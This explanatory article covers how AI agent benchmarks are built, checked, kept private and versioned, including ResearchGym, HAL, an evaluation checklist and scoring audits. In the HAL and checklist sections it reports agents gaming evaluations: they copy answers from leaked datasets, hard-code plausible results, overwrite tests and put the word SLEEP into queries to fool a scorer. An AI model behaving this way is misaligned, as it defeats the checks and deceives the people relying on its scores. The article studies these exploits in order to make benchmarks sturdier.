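*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), a benchmark in which agents try to improve on published AI research, shows what is involved in packaging other people's code. Selection began with 1,387 papers from 2025 conferences. A language model extracted facts such as the GPU memory required, and filters reduced the list to 90. People then chose five that had objective scores, room for new ideas, and experiments that could run on one GPU within about a day.

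For each paper, they did the following:

1. They removed the code for the paper's new method but kept the data, the baseline methods, the evaluation scripts and the pinned environment.
2. They put the method back temporarily and checked that the harness reproduced the published scores.
3. They checked that the starting code ran and contained no hints of the removed method.
4. They divided the task into smaller ones, usually one per dataset or setting, for a total of 39 across the five papers.
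5. They wrote a grading script and a description of the task, with the goal, the limits, the baseline scores and blanks for the agent's results.

Each run takes place in an isolated container. Putting the original method back is the step other builders are most likely to skip. It makes that method a reference submission whose expected score comes from an independent source, the published paper. The scores matched the published ones "with small deviations", and a release should include the size of those deviations as a number.

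An agent using GPT-5 beat the baselines in 1 of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the smaller tasks on average. In that one run, it also beat the original researchers' method. The agent can call the grading script while it works, so it could tune its method to the scores it later reports. Using recent papers protects against memorised solutions only for a while, because newer models may have trained on them.

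### Shared infrastructure and published logs

Most laboratories can't afford to rerun every benchmark for every new model. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), where Liu found the ungraded airline attempts, runs its benchmarks through one shared harness. Kapoor and colleagues used it for 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total. Before that, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for at least four of the models run with the same scaffold.

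An agent needs only one Python function that takes a task and returns an answer. A single command then runs the evaluation and updates the leaderboard. Hundreds of virtual machines run in parallel, which cuts evaluation time from weeks to hours. An evaluation costs an average of $13 on ScienceAgentBench but more than $450 on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark. The team didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because it would have cost about $20,000.

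The HAL team published the logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens, and used a language model to search those from four of the benchmarks. It found several problems that the scores had hidden:

- In eight cases on AssistantBench, which asks questions that require web research, agents found the answer in a published copy of the dataset or in a paper.
- Agents on two scientific benchmarks wrote plausible results into their programs to pass the tests.
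- Some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. Such a failure scores zero, the same as declining to answer.
- A scaffold in the official τ-bench repository included actual test examples in its instructions. The team noticed this only after paying for the runs, and discarded them.
- In about 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file.

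These obstacles didn't necessarily cause the failures, so they explain at most 40% of them. That is still high enough that a low score may partly reflect the harness. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that no agent evaluation is credible without this kind of log analysis. The HAL team apparently missed the ungraded airline attempts, but public logs at least give outsiders a chance to catch such oversights.

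### Whether the stored files support the score

Publishing logs helps only if they contain enough to decide whether each task succeeded. *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?* tested this on five benchmarks with a method that *AgentEval* (2026) credits to Gao and Zhou. It checks each run's stored files against a list of what the benchmark counts as success, then labels the run as a pass, a fail or unknown. With P passes and U unknowns among N runs, the true success rate lies between

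P/N and (P + U)/N

assuming that the labels themselves are correct. The results were:

| Benchmark | Reported score | Range the files support |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone tasks) | 61.0% | 15.9% to 65.9% |
| τ³-bench, retail (customer service) | 77.0% | 70.7% to 71.0% |
| AppWorld (tasks across several apps) | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| AgentDojo (usefulness and security) | 80.7% | 63.7% to 80.3% |
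| MiniWoB (small web tasks) | 40.0% | 39.3% |

The AndroidWorld range is wide because half of the runs didn't save enough of the phone's final state to decide whether they succeeded, and because the study used only 41 tasks to limit costs. More logging would narrow the range, which doesn't show that the reported 61% is wrong. The τ³-bench result is worse for the benchmark, because the reported score is six points above the top of the range. Its scorer accepted some runs in which a required action failed, and needs to be corrected.

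### Checking that the benchmark is valid

A release can meet every requirement so far and still measure the wrong thing in every laboratory that reruns it. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, July 2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to catch this problem. The checklist has two main criteria. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the scorer reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. A third part covers reporting.

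Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity and all ten with reporting. Some of the errors were large:

| Benchmark | Error | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline (customer service) | An agent that does nothing passes the deliberately impossible tasks | 38% for doing nothing |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can overwrite the tests, even inside a password-protected archive | 100% possible without solving anything |
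| KernelBench (GPU programs) | The tests vary the input numbers but not the array shapes or memory layouts | About 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Website changes broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |
| WebArena (web tasks) | The scorer ignores irrelevant extra text, and its AI judge accepts some empty answers | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |

On τ-bench, an agent that did nothing beat a GPT-4o agent that scored 35%. The 28% figure for OSWorld is probably an upper limit on how much the agent's score dropped, because it is the share of tasks that broke, and the agent would lose that much only if it could otherwise have solved all of them. Maintainers may have fixed some of these errors since 2025.

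Zhu and colleagues then used the checklist to improve CVE-Bench, the hacking benchmark. For one type of attack, its scorer had searched the database log for SLEEP without checking that the command had run. Agents could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, which inflated performance by 32.5 points.

Suitable reference submissions would have exposed most of these errors. An empty submission would have revealed the problem with τ-bench, and a known correct solution would have started failing when the OSWorld websites changed. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) also recommends control submissions for quality assurance.

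The tasks in the guide summarised by PyTorchKR ask an agent to fit curves to the peaks in a computer-generated spectrum of graphene and calculate a ratio that indicates defects. The guide describes a test script that skipped the fitting and just read off the height of each peak. The script got the expected ratio on all eight tasks, so a scorer that checked only the ratio would have given it full marks. The guide therefore added a check on the fitted values of each peak.

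### Openness and secrecy

Anyone can check a public test set, but agents can look up its answers and models can train on them, as earlier cases of leakage showed. A private test set avoids this, but then outsiders can't check it for errors like those in the table. Zhu and colleagues' checklist includes both open data and protection against contamination, but a benchmark builder can't fully provide both.

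The Hugging Face guide *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, ariG23498 and colleagues, November 2026) argues for openness and treats maintenance as part of the work. Evaluations with private methods, code and data are harder for others to scrutinise or build on, while open ones are easier to update and compare. But the guide doesn't recommend publishing everything. According to PyTorchKR, it treats what to open and what to protect as a separate decision for each of the tasks, environment, verifier, logs and results. This is more useful than labelling a whole benchmark open or closed.

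There are four common compromises:

| Method | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public and private splits | The scorer and the public tasks | The private tasks may contain different errors |
| Hidden scoring server | The scores of their own submissions | Repeated submissions reveal information about the answers |
| Canary string | Everything | It relies on model developers to act on it |
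| Freshly generated tasks | The generator and all past tasks | New tasks may differ in difficulty |

In a split release, the builder publishes some tasks with their answers and keeps the rest for final scoring. Both sets should be drawn at random from the same source. Then a candidate that scores much higher on the public set has probably adapted to it or seen the answers. If the private tasks are newer or harder, that could also explain the gap.

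A hidden scoring server keeps the answers on the maintainer's machine, so users have to trust that the maintainer doesn't change the data or the scorer without telling them. If the maintainer publishes a hash of the private files in advance and releases the files later, anyone can check that they match. The files should include a long random string. Without it, someone who knew the file format could find the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions by hashing all 1,048,576 possible answer files. The server also has to limit how often people can submit, as with any reused test set.

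A canary string is a unique piece of random text that the builder puts in every file of a benchmark so that model developers can find those files in their training data and remove them. If a model can complete the string, its training data almost certainly included a file that contained it. Failure to complete the string is only weak evidence that the model hasn't seen the benchmark, because it may have been trained on a file without memorising the string, or on a copy of the tasks that lacked it. The string is easy to add, but it doesn't stop an agent with internet access from opening the files.

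Freshly generated tasks avoid the problem of old answers. AndroidWorld fills its 116 task templates with random values, which gives millions of variations, according to *SE-GA* (2026). But two laboratories that draw different variations may get different scores for the same agent. The study of self-generated tools avoids this by running one variation per template, all from seed index 0. If everyone does that, AndroidWorld becomes a fixed public test. A maintainer could instead keep the seed secret until the submission deadline and then publish it so others can recreate the exact tasks. However, new values don't protect against an agent that has learned a fixed procedure for each template.

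Publishing a full log of a private test would reveal the tasks and often the answers, so the maintainer has to keep the log private until retiring those tasks.

Researchers can now run a private benchmark without their own computing infrastructure. In *Evaluating agents entirely on the Hub*, Rogge and Jibbscript (2026) tested six open models on a private engineering benchmark from Google. They hosted the whole evaluation on Hugging Face's servers, including the isolated containers and the logs, and published the code they used to run it.

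For most benchmarks, the best choice is probably to publish the scorer, the environment and a public split with complete logs, and to keep a second split from the same source private, with its hash in the manifest. When the maintainer replaces the private split, they can publish the old one so that outsiders can check the earlier results. A canary string is worth adding in any case.

### When to version, repair or retire a benchmark

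Every published score should include the harness version. A three-part number works well if each part has a definite meaning:

- The first part changes if a stored submission could get a different score, for example after a bug fix, a new time limit or a corrected answer.
- The second changes if the maintainer adds tasks that have a separate score, so that the old score still means the same thing.
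- The third changes for documentation and other edits that can't affect a score.

Before each release, the maintainer should rescore the reference submissions. If any score moves beyond its tolerance, the version's first number has to change. It also has to change whenever the scoring code does, even if every score stays within tolerance, because a few reference submissions can't cover every case. The change log should list the affected tasks, the reason for the change, and the old and new reference scores. Old images and data need to remain available so that others can check results from earlier versions.

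Repair makes sense when the faults are limited and the tasks still measure something useful. For example, the maintainer of OSWorld could replace the live websites used in its 13 broken tasks with stored copies, or remove those tasks, and release the result as a new version.

Retiring a benchmark makes more sense when the answers are widely known, when nobody can restore the original conditions, or when the scorer's errors are larger than the differences between the leading candidates. SWE-bench Verified met the last condition by November 2026. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that neighbouring agents in its top ten differ by less than the errors in its tests. Correcting those errors changed the order of neighbours no more than deleting a random sixth of each agent's successes did. A repair would therefore produce a new ranking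 at the top, with little reason to trust it more than the old one.

The usual response is to release a harder version. Dong and colleagues argue that raising the pass mark on the same tasks leaves the same problem at the new mark, because each run still ends as a pass or a fail. On ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests, the top ten agents have different contest scores but all tie when judged only on whether they beat the median human. The tasks can still separate the agents, so the benchmark needs a different score rather than new tasks. Dong and colleagues propose one based on the logarithm of the ratio between the agent's result and a reference result, with upper and lower limits. They date each reference result and report cost separately.

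This remedy requires something to measure, such as a contest score or a speedup. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are bug fixes, which mostly either work or don't, so researchers should probably stop using it to rank the best agents. It can still be useful for testing smaller models, whose scores differ by more than the errors in the tests.
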